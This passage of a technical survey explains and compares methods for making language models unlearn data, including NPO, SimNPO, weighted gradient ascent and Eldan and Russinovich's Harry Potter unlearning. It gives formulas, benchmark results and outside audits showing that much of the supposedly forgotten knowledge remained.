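The ratio is calculated over whole answers, so small drops in each token's probability can reduce it tenfold. In a 20-token answer, a drop of 11% per token is enough, for example from 0.99 to 0.88. The model would still give the same answer at that point, but with β = 1 the gradient has already lost more than four fifths of its strength. A smaller β lets the ascent run for longer.

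### How much more slowly the model diverges

Zhang and colleagues compare gradient ascent and NPO in logistic regression, with no more forget examples than weights and with nearly orthogonal inputs. The distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps t under gradient ascent, but only like log t under NPO. Increasing t from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the distance by 100 under gradient ascent and by about 2 under NPO.

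NPO still never converges, because its loss reaches zero only when the forgotten answer has zero probability. A retrained model would give that answer a much higher probability, so whoever runs NPO has to choose when to stop. This choice is easier than with gradient ascent because the measurements stay stable for longer. On TOFU's 1% set, the forget quality of ascent peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped sharply, while that of NPO levelled off after several passes through the data.

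The retain term still matters. In tests on the 10% set, raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but raising it to 5 lowered forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain term preserves the form of the answers while the NPO term changes the facts in them, so the answers resemble a retrained model's wrong guesses. With retain weights of 5 and 12, they could make the model forget 50% and 90% of the invented authors, respectively, with forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55.

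### The objection to the reference model

NPO weights each answer's gradient by how far the answer's probability has fallen from its original value. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this distributes the unlearning effort badly. Suppose two answers both have a probability of 0.1 now, but one began at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. With β = 1, their weights are 0.2 and 0.67 respectively, so the answer that the model had memorised more strongly gets the smaller weight.

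The weight is also 1 for every example at the first step, so NPO starts as plain gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues found that NPO reduced the model's utility more in the early passes than their own method did. When they split TOFU's 5% set by answer length, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer answers and 0.58 on the shorter ones. Its forget quality was close to zero on strongly memorised answers.

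Their method, SimNPO, removes the reference model and divides by the number of tokens in the answer, |y|:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac2\beta\log\Bigl(1+\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\Bigr)$$

With β = 1, the power π_θ^(1/|y|) is the geometric mean q of the token probabilities, and the weight on the ascent gradient is

$$W' = \frac{2q}{1+q}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}$$

At q = 0.9, this weight is 0.095 for an answer of 10 tokens and 0.019 for one of 50, so short answers are weighted more heavily. If q falls to 0.1, the weight for the 10-token answer drops to 0.018, about a fifth of its earlier value. The NPO weight for the same answer would be less than a billionth, because the probability of the whole answer would have fallen by a factor of 9^10.

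In a Llama model with 7 billion weights, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 on TOFU's 5% set, against 0.79 for NPO, with almost the same utility. Fan and colleagues also tested both methods on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model has to forget either news articles or the Harry Potter books. After forgetting the books, the SimNPO model scored 48 on questions about retained text, compared with 24 for the NPO model and 75 for a retrained model. On questions about the forgotten books, the SimNPO model scored 0 and the retrained model 29, so SimNPO suppressed more than retraining would have.

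### Measuring the damage

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, propose a way to see what each objective does at each step. If an unlearning loss L_u has gradient ∇L_u, a small descent step of size η changes the ordinary training loss R on some dataset D by about −η∇R·∇L_u. They call the dot product the *G-effect*:

$$e = \nabla R(D)\cdot\nabla L_u$$

A negative G-effect means the step makes the model worse on D. A good objective has a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and one of zero or more on everything else.

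Wang and colleagues tracked both values over about 60 steps on TOFU's 5% set. Under gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000 and the value for other data followed a similar curve, so the damage to other data was about as large as the forgetting. The effects were largest in the layers nearest the input, apart from the embedding layer. With NPO, both values were much closer to zero, and with β = 1 or 2 the damage to other data was smaller than the forgetting.

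Wang and colleagues then asked whether NPO does more than stop early. NPO's weights favour examples whose ascent gradients do little harm to performance on other data. But those examples often contribute little to forgetting, and some examples that did serious harm kept weights of 0.4 to 0.6. Their analysis is a first-order estimate that ignores curvature, and they note that the training loss may be a poor measure of what a model knows.

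### Weighting each token

*Weighted gradient ascent* (WGA) counteracts the growing push of plain ascent by multiplying each token's term by a power of the token's own probability:

$$L_{\text{WGA}} = \sum_t p_t^{\alpha}\,\log p_t$$

If the weight p^α is treated as a constant at each step, the size of the gradient that lowers the correct token's logit changes from 1 − p to p^α(1 − p).

| Probability p | Plain ascent | α = 1 | α = 5 |
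|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.000009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0000000001 |

Yin and colleagues call a loss *token-saturating* if its push fades to zero as p approaches 0, as WGA's does for any positive α. WGA also corrects a fault that remains in NPO, which gives one weight to a whole answer and so still pushes tokens the model never learned to predict harder than memorised ones. With α = 5, the value Wang and colleagues used for the smaller forget sets, WGA gives a token at p = 0.01 almost no push.

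The next table gives their results for Llama-2-7B with a KL retain term. Extraction strength is high if the model can complete an answer from a short opening.

| Forget set | Method | Extraction strength, forgotten | Extraction strength, retained | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 10⁻³² |
| 5% | Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 10⁻¹² |
| 5% | NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
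| 5% | WGA | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10% | NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 10⁻¹² |
| 10% | WGA | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 10⁻²⁵ |

WGA removed more of the answers targeted for forgetting than NPO did, and kept far more of the other answers. But its forget quality is worse than NPO's, so its outputs are even easier to tell apart from a retrained model's. Wang and colleagues accept this because they want to erase as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, and they recommend WGA as the default.

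The forget quality of 10⁻¹⁰ for NPO is far below the 0.79 that Fan and colleagues measured for the same model and forget set. The two groups used different retain terms and chose their settings differently, and such choices can evidently matter more than the forget loss. The ranking reverses again in a later comparison, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which scored forgetting and utility on TOFU's 10% set.

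| Method | Forgetting, 1B model | Utility, 1B model | Forgetting, 8B model | Utility, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| SimNPO | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| WGA | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Here NPO forgets as much as retraining does, while SimNPO and WGA leave more of the knowledge in place.

### Bounding the weights

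*Stable Forgetting*, from 2025, keeps the ascent loss but limits how far the weights can move. Under ascent, the logits grow without limit. The last layer computes them by multiplying its weights by the previous layer's activations. If those activations stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit; otherwise, the gradients sometimes become arbitrarily large.

*Stable Forgetting* limits weight growth by modifying LoRA, a common adapter method that freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction AB^T, where A and B are thin matrices with few entries. It replaces the correction with sin(ωAB^T), applied entry by entry with a fixed frequency ω, so that no entry of the correction can exceed 1 in size. Applying the sine to the original weights instead would destroy what they store. Only the feed-forward layers get the sine, because the attention weights grew much less.

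In a test of gradient difference on Phi-1.5, run for 1,000 iterations on TOFU's 10% forget set, the gradient norm rose to about 100,000 with ordinary adapters but stayed between 10 and 100 with adapters that used a sine function. The sine adapters reached a forget quality of 0.94, compared with 10⁻¹⁵ for ordinary adapters, and matched the retrained model's utility. Replacing the sine with the hyperbolic tangent, another bounded function, gave a forget quality of 0.34.

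The paper describes this as a gain of about three orders of magnitude over the strongest competing method, but in its own results ME+GD, also with adapters, reached 0.79. The sine model also reproduced less of the forgotten answers than a retrained model would, with a ROUGE-L recall of 0.22 against 0.43. A limit on the weights prevents the explosion but doesn't determine where forgetting should stop.

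### Mixing in other text

In *label smoothing*, a classifier trains on a target that moves a little weight from the correct class to the others. With three classes and a smoothing rate r of 0.3, the target (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With r = −0.3, it becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1).

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies this to whole passages. It matches each forget passage with K − 1 harmless passages on similar subjects, taken from the retain set or written by another language model. Reversing the signs for ascent gives the forget passage's training loss a weight of −(1 − (K − 1)r/K) and each harmless passage's loss a weight of −r/K. With K = 5 and r = −2, these weights are −2.6 and +0.4, so the model unlearns the forget passage and learns the four harmless ones.

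With a negative r, this is a form of gradient difference with carefully chosen retain data. The weights always add up to −1, so ascent outweighs descent by the same amount whatever the value of r, and the loss still has no lower bound. Pang and colleagues derive the best r, which makes the next update as short as possible, but it changes during training, so they use it only to predict the sign of r and choose the value by experiment.

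The measurements fit this reading. Plain ascent on Harry Potter text drove OPT-2.7B to a perplexity of about 10⁷¹. Setting r = −2 lowered this to 671,000, which is still worse than blind guessing, and r = −0.2 gave a higher perplexity than plain ascent. On MUSE's news articles, the score on retained knowledge rose from 0 to 1.95, compared with 55 for a retrained model. Results were better on TOFU's 1% set, where forget quality for OPT-2.7B rose from 0.05 to 0.40.

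### Where the probability goes

All these losses lower the probability of particular answers. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so something else must become more likely.

Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 0.90, a synonym 0.08 and all other words together 0.02. If only the right word's logit changes, and it falls until the word's probability is 0.01, the other words share the remaining 0.99 in their old proportions, so the synonym gets 0.79. Gradient ascent makes this worse because it also raises the synonym's logit more than those of less likely words. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) identifies this weakness in ascent on the training loss.

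Li and colleagues call this the *squeezing effect*. One TOFU question is which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The original model replied that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. Unlearning with NPO reduced the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model now answered, "She mainly writes in English."

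A retrained model might guess English too, so one example is weak evidence. Li and colleagues generated many answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had another language model judge how close each was in meaning to the correct answer. The most probable answers were the closest. Answers from the NPO model were nearly as close, and clearly closer than those from a retrained model. During training, both ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of the close answers. Ascent eventually destroyed them along with everything else, but they stayed probable under NPO.

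*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, by Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), addresses a related problem. NPO can lower a word's probability by raising the logits of unrelated words, which distorts the model. They separate the words that carry the unwanted facts from general ones, keep training on the general words, and apply NPO's curve to the unwanted words' logits:

$$-\frac2\beta\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(z_{ref}-z_\theta)\bigr)$$

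where z is the average logit of those words. This avoids raising other logits directly, and the model kept most of its utility on TOFU's 5% set, where utility under NPO fell from 0.76 to 0.11. But it is the case in the worked example, in which only one logit falls and the synonym takes over.

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is to unlearn the alternatives as well. One version, BS-T, spreads the ascent target at each position over the model's k most probable tokens. It puts a share λ on them in proportion to their probabilities and leaves 1 − λ on the correct token. An alternative with probability p_v then gets an upward push of

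$$p_v\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{P_k}\right)$$

instead of p_v, where P_k is the total probability of the k tokens. The push turns downward only if λ is larger than P_k. With λ = 0.5 and P_k = 0.98, it merely halves. The other version, BS-S, samples whole answers that the model is confident in and adds them to the forget set, so it covers rewordings of a full sentence, but only those that the sampling finds.

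In their tests, the probability of close alternatives fell steadily under both versions. On TOFU's 10% set, a combined score for forgetting and utility was only slightly higher with BS-S than with NPO (0.61 against 0.58 on the 1B model, and 0.64 against 0.63 on the 8B model). That score relies largely on the kind of automatic measures that Li and colleagues consider misleading. Their language-model judge also rated the new methods higher.

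Losses based on entropy don't need a list of alternatives, since spreading probability evenly makes the most likely tokens less likely. In *BLADE* (2026), the gradient becomes exactly zero once the entropy reaches a chosen fraction τ of its maximum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and τ = 0.5, that threshold is the entropy of a uniform guess among about 224 tokens. But a retrained model can be far more certain than that, because it has learned what such answers look like.

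Tests with reworded questions suggest that the problem persists. *TULIP* (2026) found that the forget quality of both NPO and SimNPO dropped sharply on TOFU's rephrased questions. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a 1B model's score on paraphrased questions about the forgotten authors was 90.5 before unlearning, 47.5 after NPO, 53.0 after WGA and 54.6 after SimNPO. The paper's method, which learns how much weight each token should get, reduced it to 37.5. Another loss, JensUn, reduced it to 0 but also cut the model's score on the retained questions by 97%.

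## Training towards generic predictions: Eldan and Russinovich

Most of the losses so far lower the probability of the forgotten text without specifying what should replace it. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, chose the replacement first. For every token in the Harry Potter books, they estimated what a model not trained on the books would predict in its place. They then trained a language model to make those predictions, using ordinary gradient descent.

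Eldan and Russinovich worked on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Meta had used more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train it, while the final unlearning run took one or two GPU-hours.

### Two objections to a negated loss

Eldan and Russinovich report that reversing the sign of the loss on the books did not give promising results. In one of the two examples they use to explain why, Harry Potter walks up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is", and the next word is "Harry". This word can be predicted without having read the books, because the name is already in the sentence. A negated loss would still lower the probability of "Harry", so the model would unlearn the meaning of "my name is". Predicting most tokens in a novel similarly takes a general command of language.

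The other sentence begins "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The original model gives nearly all its probability to "Ron" and "Hermione". Gradient ascent would lower the probability of "Ron" only slowly at first, and then "Hermione" would become the most likely word. Li and colleagues later measured this squeezing effect.

A better training target for each token in the books is what a model that had never trained on them would predict at that position. Eldan and Russinovich call this the *generic prediction*, and they estimate it by combining two techniques, neither of which requires retraining.

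### Learning the books better in order to forget them

There is no known way to subtract a book from a trained model, but training the model further on the book is easy. Eldan and Russinovich trained the original model further on the Harry Potter books to get a *reinforced model*, which favours Harry Potter completions even when the prompt doesn't mention the books. For example, it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione.

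Tokens whose logits rise during this extra training are probably specific to the books. Let v_baseline be the original model's logits at some position and v_reinforced the reinforced model's. The generic logits are then

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\bigr)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula penalises tokens whose logits the extra training raised and leaves the others unchanged. The constant α sets the size of the penalty, and Eldan and Russinovich used α = 5.

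This fails in two situations. In one, the reinforced model has learned the plot better and may predict that Harry is looking for Hermione in a scene where the original model predicts Ron. Suppose the original logits are 10 for "Ron", 9 for "Hermione" and 7 for "her", and the extra training changes the first two to 9 and 12. The formula then leaves "Ron" at 10 and cuts "Hermione" to −6. If these were the only three words, the probability of "Ron" would rise from 0.71 to 0.95, although "Ron" is just as specific to the books.

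The formula also fails when the preceding text contains a character's name. The original model may then give the next word such a high probability that further training hardly raises that word's logit, which leaves the formula almost no increase to use.

### Renaming the characters

The original model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic", whereas a model never trained on text about him might continue it with "art" or "the sciences". Eldan and Russinovich estimate the second model's predictions by replacing the character's name with an ordinary one and letting the original model continue the sentence.

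Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from the books and asked it to list the distinctive names and expressions, with a generic substitute for each that would fit the text. The combined dictionary has about 1,500 entries. It replaces "Harry" with "Jon", "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" with "Skyball".

The original model receives the renamed text only to produce the predictions. In the final training, the model receives the real text, names included, and learns to continue it with those predictions. This should make it lose the connection between Harry Potter and magic.

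Eldan and Russinovich reject the simpler idea of replacing the model's internal representation of "Harry" with that of "Jon", because the model would keep all its knowledge under another name. A user could recover it by making the same swap in the question and reversing it in the answer.

### One token from start to finish

The two techniques meet in the algorithm that builds the training data.

1. Split the books into blocks of 512 tokens and replace every dictionary entry in a block with its substitute.
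2. Run the original model on the renamed block and record its logits at each position. A substitute may have more or fewer tokens than the original term, so the algorithm keeps a map between positions in the two versions.
3. Run the reinforced model on the real block.
4. Combine the two sets of logits with the formula above, with the logits from step 2 in place of v_baseline.
5. Take the token with the highest combined logit as the label for that position.

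Step 4 differs from the formula as first stated because the two models now receive different texts. The increase therefore includes the effects of both the real names and the extra training. This helps where the names alone had made the original model certain of its prediction, since its input in step 2 no longer contains them.

Consider a position where the book has "Ron", and suppose that enough hints survive the renaming for the original model still to favour him.

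| Token | Original model, renamed text | Reinforced model, real text | Increase | Combined logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 |
| Hermione | 9 | 11 | 2 | 9 − 5 × 2 = −1 |
| her | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The label is "her". Both friends' names lose their lead, which gradient ascent on "Ron" alone would not achieve. In this example α has to exceed 1.5. With α = 1, the logits would be 8, 7 and 7, and the label would still be "Ron".

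Because of the ReLU, the formula relies on the overall level of the logits staying about the same during the extra training. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so reinforced logits of 9, 8 and 4 give the same predictions as 12, 11 and 7. But with 9, 8 and 4, the ReLU would output zero for all three words, and the formula would keep "Ron". The version without the ReLU doesn't have this weakness, but Eldan and Russinovich found that it gave worse results.

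In one passage from their training data, the label for "Ron" is "her", the label for "Ravenclaw" is "the", and the wands that the characters point become a "gaze". Where a word has nothing to do with the books, the increase should be close to zero, so the label is the original model's top prediction. These positions act as a retain term, so the method needs no retain set.

### Keeping the names consistent

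Renaming creates a problem when a name occurs twice. In the renamed version of "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the original model is given "Jon" at the start and predicts "Jon" at the end. The final training pairs that prediction with the real text, so the model would learn that someone called Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that models trained this way produced such inconsistencies.

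Eldan and Russinovich changed the loss to ignore repeat appearances of a dictionary term within a block, so the model never trained on the second "Harry". They also lowered the logits of substitutes whose originals had already appeared, which made "Jon" less likely to become the label at other positions.

### The final training run

The last step minimises the usual training loss, with the real text as input and the generic labels as targets:

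$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(\text{label}_t \mid \text{real text before } t)$$

Like TOFU's refusal loss, this loss has a lower bound. But each label is a single token, so training pushes the model towards certainty even where a retrained model would divide its probability among several plausible words.

The data were the books (2.1 million tokens) and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries about them. The reinforced model trained on this text for three passes, and the unlearning run made two passes at one third of the learning rate. The table shows the next-token probabilities after "Harry Potter studies" during that run.

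| Next token | Before | 40 steps | 80 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 0.224 | 0.183 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| at | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.211 | 0.094 |
| the | 0.086 | 0.200 | 0.275 | 0.574 |
| law | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.027 |

The probability of "magic" disappears, and most of it goes to words that could follow anybody's name.

### Familiarity and general ability

To measure what the model still knew about the books, Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 write 300 text openings based on random passages. The model completed them, and GPT-4 graded the completions. A completion that reveals a name or detail unique to the books scores 1. One that introduces typical themes such as wizards without a hint in the opening scores 0.2, and lucky guesses score 0. The average, called the familiarity score, fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after unlearning. GPT-4 was an unreliable grader, so Eldan and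 Russinovich also inspected the final model's completions by hand.

Another version of the score uses 30 openings and adds up the probability that the model gives to next tokens specific to the books. The table shows both scores and the results of seven standard tests of science knowledge, reading and common sense. The last column shows an ablation that leaves out the reinforced model and relies on renaming alone.

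| Measure | Original | 20 steps | 120 steps | Renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 | matched to the full method |
| Familiarity, probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 | not reported |
| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-easy | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
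| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

After 20 steps, familiarity had fallen by 86%, while scores on the general tests had barely changed. The remaining 100 steps lowered the ARC-challenge score from 0.431 to 0.414 and the other scores by similar amounts. Results were similar on Phi-1.5, which Eldan and Russinovich first trained on the books.

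These scores are not compared with those of a retrained model, which would be an awkward standard for this task because the web is full of summaries, reviews and fan sites. A model trained on everything except the books would still be able to identify Ron and Hermione, so a familiarity score near zero probably means more forgetting than retraining would cause. Eldan and Russinovich expect the method to remove related material such as encyclopaedia articles too, and suggest training the model on that material again afterwards.

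They also found a few leaks. When asked for a list of fictional schools, for example, the model still included Hogwarts. They judged that none of these answers required having read the books.

### What each ingredient contributes

Neither technique worked as well alone. With the reinforced model but no renaming, the familiarity score never dropped by more than "a factor of 0.3". That phrase is ambiguous, but on either reading the score stayed above 0.08, and the model could still identify Harry's best friends. Renaming alone could match the full method's familiarity score, but it damaged general ability more, as the table shows. The difference was largest on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to.

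The ablation helps explain a score that appears in many comparisons. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists a method called "Who's Harry Potter", but tested only a formula applied while the model generates text. The formula subtracts a multiple of the difference between a reinforced model's probabilities and the original's, without any renaming or final training. On the Harry Potter books, this reduced the score for reproducing passages from 99.8 to 18.0, close to a retrained model's 14.3. The score for answering questions about the books fell only from 59.4 to 55.7, against 28.9 for the retrained model. These results agree with the finding that reinforcement alone is weak, but they don't measure the full method.

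### What outsiders found in the released model

Eldan and Russinovich published the unlearned model and asked others to look for remaining knowledge. The first audit, *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), appeared within weeks. It introduces a test for recognising training text, based on the tokens to which a model assigns the lowest probability. The paper splits the first four books into about 1,000 passages and compares the test's scores under the original and unlearned models. The two scores differed by no more than about 15% for 188 passages, which suggests that unlearning had little effect on them. Given the first 200 words of these passages, the unlearned model mostly wrote something else, but GPT-4 rated 5.3% of its continuations as very similar to the real story.

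The same audit found that the model still answered some questions about the books correctly. Some of these answers credited the facts to an invented series with a similar title. In those cases the training had changed the names associated with a fact but had not removed the fact.

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, found remnants of the books in the model with almost no effort. In ten informal trials, the model named Harry Potter twice and came close two other times, and one answer attributed the books to Terry Pratchett. Ten trials are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are enough to support his conclusion that the claim to have effectively erased the model's ability to recall the books was "overbroad".

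The most thorough audit is by Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They measured a familiarity score of 0.09 for the unlearned model, 77% below the original's. Eldan and Russinovich had reported a 98% fall, but the two groups may have used different versions of GPT-4 to grade familiarity. The unlearned model still scored lower than the original in Spanish and Russian, although the original was also weak in these languages. Prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions raised familiarity modestly, as did a short summary of the series or the opening lines of the first book.

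Further training had a larger effect. After the unlearned model was fine-tuned on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, its familiarity was close to the original model's starting level. The audit has no control model that had never seen the books, so it can't separate recovered knowledge from knowledge the model learned from those sentences.

Lynch and colleagues got a different result when they stopped using the familiarity score. The unlearned model did nearly as well as the original on trivia questions with two possible answers, and better on questions with short written answers. They suspect that the familiarity score overstates how well this particular method works. A model earns points on it by writing words specific to the books, which the training taught this model to avoid. It can answer a two-choice question without those words, by writing only A or B.

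They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct answer from the model's internal activity. For easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original.

Two other groups found the same pattern with different tests.

- Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, compared the model's loss on true and false answers. Unlearning raised the loss on the true ones, but it stayed clearly below the loss on the false ones. An automated search for prompts, which had no access to the answers, drew out 57% of the correct answers from the original model and 50% from the unlearned one.
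- *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter was 66.4% before unlearning and 58.6% after it. A competing method introduced in the same paper lowered it to 38.3% and did less damage on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The original model scored 47.0 on MMLU, the model of Eldan and Russinovich 43.1 and the competing one 45.3.

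Lynch and colleagues found that the method also lowered the model's familiarity with four of five related subjects that it should have left alone, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. The original paper's general benchmarks could not reveal this because they contain few questions on such subjects.

An alternative that needs no training is to instruct the original model to behave as if it didn't know the books. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, found that this halved the 7B model's familiarity score, a smaller reduction than 20 steps of unlearning achieve. The instruction also cut accuracy on HellaSwag from 0.577 to 0.189, so training was better on both counts for this model. The 13B version of Llama 2 followed the instruction better, and with it had a lower familiarity score than the 7B model had after 20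 steps of unlearning. The instruction leaves the weights unchanged, however, so anyone who has them can omit it.

### Why renaming works, and what one name gets wrong

Eldan and Russinovich justified renaming by intuition and results. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains it causally. A model continues a sentence about a person using both the preceding words and its stored knowledge of that person. To remove the influence of that knowledge, one can average the model's predictions over many different lives the person might have had. Replacing the person's name with someone else's supplies one such life.

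In effect, the original method samples only one substitute name. If that name leads the model to predict 1923 as the birth year of the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, training teaches it the specific falsehood that Wattenbach was born in 1923. If 20 substitutes each lead the model to give a different year a probability of 0.9, the average gives each year only 0.045, and the model learns to be uncertain. Liu and colleagues used 20 names, and the resulting model answered more than 90% of questions about the forgotten people by saying that the information was unavailable, although it had not been trained to refuse.

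Liu and colleagues also trace the sudden changes of subject to a missing step. The original method takes its predictions from text about Jon and never changes the name back to Harry, so the model may start writing about Jon halfway through a passage about Harry. They fix this by moving the probability of the substitute name to the real one before training. They also tell the model to use its knowledge of the substitute person, because other facts in the text may contradict the new name.

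With these changes and no retain data, the method achieved some of the best forget quality on TOFU's 10% set, while a reimplementation of the original method did not pass the 0.05 threshold. Using 20 substitute names instead of one led to fewer invented answers but a worse match with the retrained model, because the average of 20 predictions is flatter than a retrained model's output.

Renaming also works only if the name comes before the fact. A sentence such as "Germany is the birth country of" has no name to replace yet, and the country is already a cue for the person's name.

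### The limits the authors saw

Eldan and Russinovich anticipated much of this criticism. They tested the model only by prompting it, and they warned that such tests may miss knowledge that a more determined attempt could extract, for instance from token probabilities. They also considered Harry Potter an unusually favourable case because the books are full of invented words and distinctive names. Non-fiction has fewer of these, and it conveys ideas and perspectives that a dictionary of names does not capture. GPT-4 also had prior knowledge of the books when it compiled the dictionary. Preliminary experiments suggested that a dictionary could be compiled without such knowledge, and Eldan and Russinovich proposed counting unusual word sequences as a substitute.

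Russinovich and Salem (2025) pursue a narrower goal in *Obliviate*, trying only to stop a model from reproducing text word for word while keeping its ability to answer questions about Harry Potter. At regular intervals in a protected passage, they take the original model's ten most likely next tokens, delete the correct one and rescale the remaining probabilities. They then train the model to match that distribution at those positions and its original predictions everywhere else.

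Russinovich and Salem tested this on four models with 6 to 8 billion weights. The longest sequence of words that the models' output shared with ten deliberately memorised articles fell from between about 270 and 380 words to fewer than 12, and scores on four general tests stayed within 1% of their previous values. As in the 2023 objection to gradient ascent, deleting "Ron" from the list would still leave "Hermione" at the top. That is enough to prevent word-for-word copying, because a single different word can change the rest of the passage. They limit their claim to ordinary use and accept that a determined attacker might still extract the text.

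## Other ways to estimate the retrained model's outputs

Eldan and Russinovich estimated a retrained model's predictions by changing names in the text, which works only when the knowledge is tied to names. Other researchers measure how each training example affects a model's outputs, or train a model on the forget set and subtract what it learned.

### Missing targets

Gradient ascent raises the loss on every forgotten example, but retraining without those examples would raise some losses a lot and others hardly at all. A developer who hasn't retrained the model doesn't know each example's target, which is its loss under a retrained model. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the *missing targets* problem.

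Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.01 on each of two photographs it is meant to forget. Retraining would raise the loss to 0.1 on the first, an ordinary picture of a cat, and to 3 on the second, an odd picture that the classifier had memorised. If gradient ascent stops early, the odd picture is still partly memorised, but if it continues until that picture's loss is 3, it has probably pushed the ordinary picture's loss far above 0.1. Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual images during a run of SCRUB, which combines ascent and descent, and found that the predictions on many of them approached the retrained model's and then moved away.

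Some target losses are close to the current loss. In a plain-language account of their work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues mention a sentence in Harry Potter about a man making telephone calls and shouting. Other books contain similar sentences, so a model that had never read Harry Potter might predict this one almost as well. Retraining can also raise the loss on retained examples that resemble forgotten ones, but a retain term penalises any such rise.

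Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that a retrained model's accuracy on a randomly chosen forget set is close to its accuracy on new data. With 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance of a gap above 5 percentage points is at most 1.3%. A good classifier should therefore still label most of the forgotten images correctly after unlearning, and a method that makes it fail on them moves it away from the retrained model.

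### Predicting the effect of a deletion

Data attribution estimates how training examples affect a model's predictions. Georgiev and colleagues use *datamodels*, which predict the output on an input x from the list of examples in the training set S′:

$$\hat f_x(S') = \beta_0 + \sum_{i\in S'}\beta_i(x)$$

The coefficient β_i(x) is the amount that training on example i adds to the output on x. To find the coefficients, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 classifiers, each on a random half of the data, and fitted a separate linear regression to their outputs for each input and each class.

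Deleting the forget set F then means subtracting its coefficients from the current model's output f_x(θ):

$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x)$$

For example, suppose a classifier gives a forgotten photograph a score of 6.0 for "dog". The photograph's own coefficient is 2.0, and two similar photographs in the forget set have coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3. The predicted score after retraining is 6.0 − (2.0 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 3.2. Using only the photograph's own coefficient would give 4.0. Georgiev and colleagues found that this shortcut works for random forget sets but not for groups of related images, such as dogs facing the same way, because related images reinforce each other.

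### Training the network towards the prediction

The formula for h(x) could serve as the unlearned model, but every new input would need its own regression. *Datamodel matching* uses the predictions on a limited set of inputs to update the weights instead:

1. Take the forget set and a random sample of the retain set.
2. Compute h(x) for each of these examples.
3. Starting from the original weights, run gradient descent on the squared difference between the network's outputs and h(x).

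The gradient on each output is proportional to f_x(θ) − h(x), the output minus its target, so it pushes the output down if it is too high, up if it is too low, and not at all once it reaches the target. Examples that reach their targets early mostly stay there while the others are still moving toward theirs. A retain sample of about 4% of the training data was enough.

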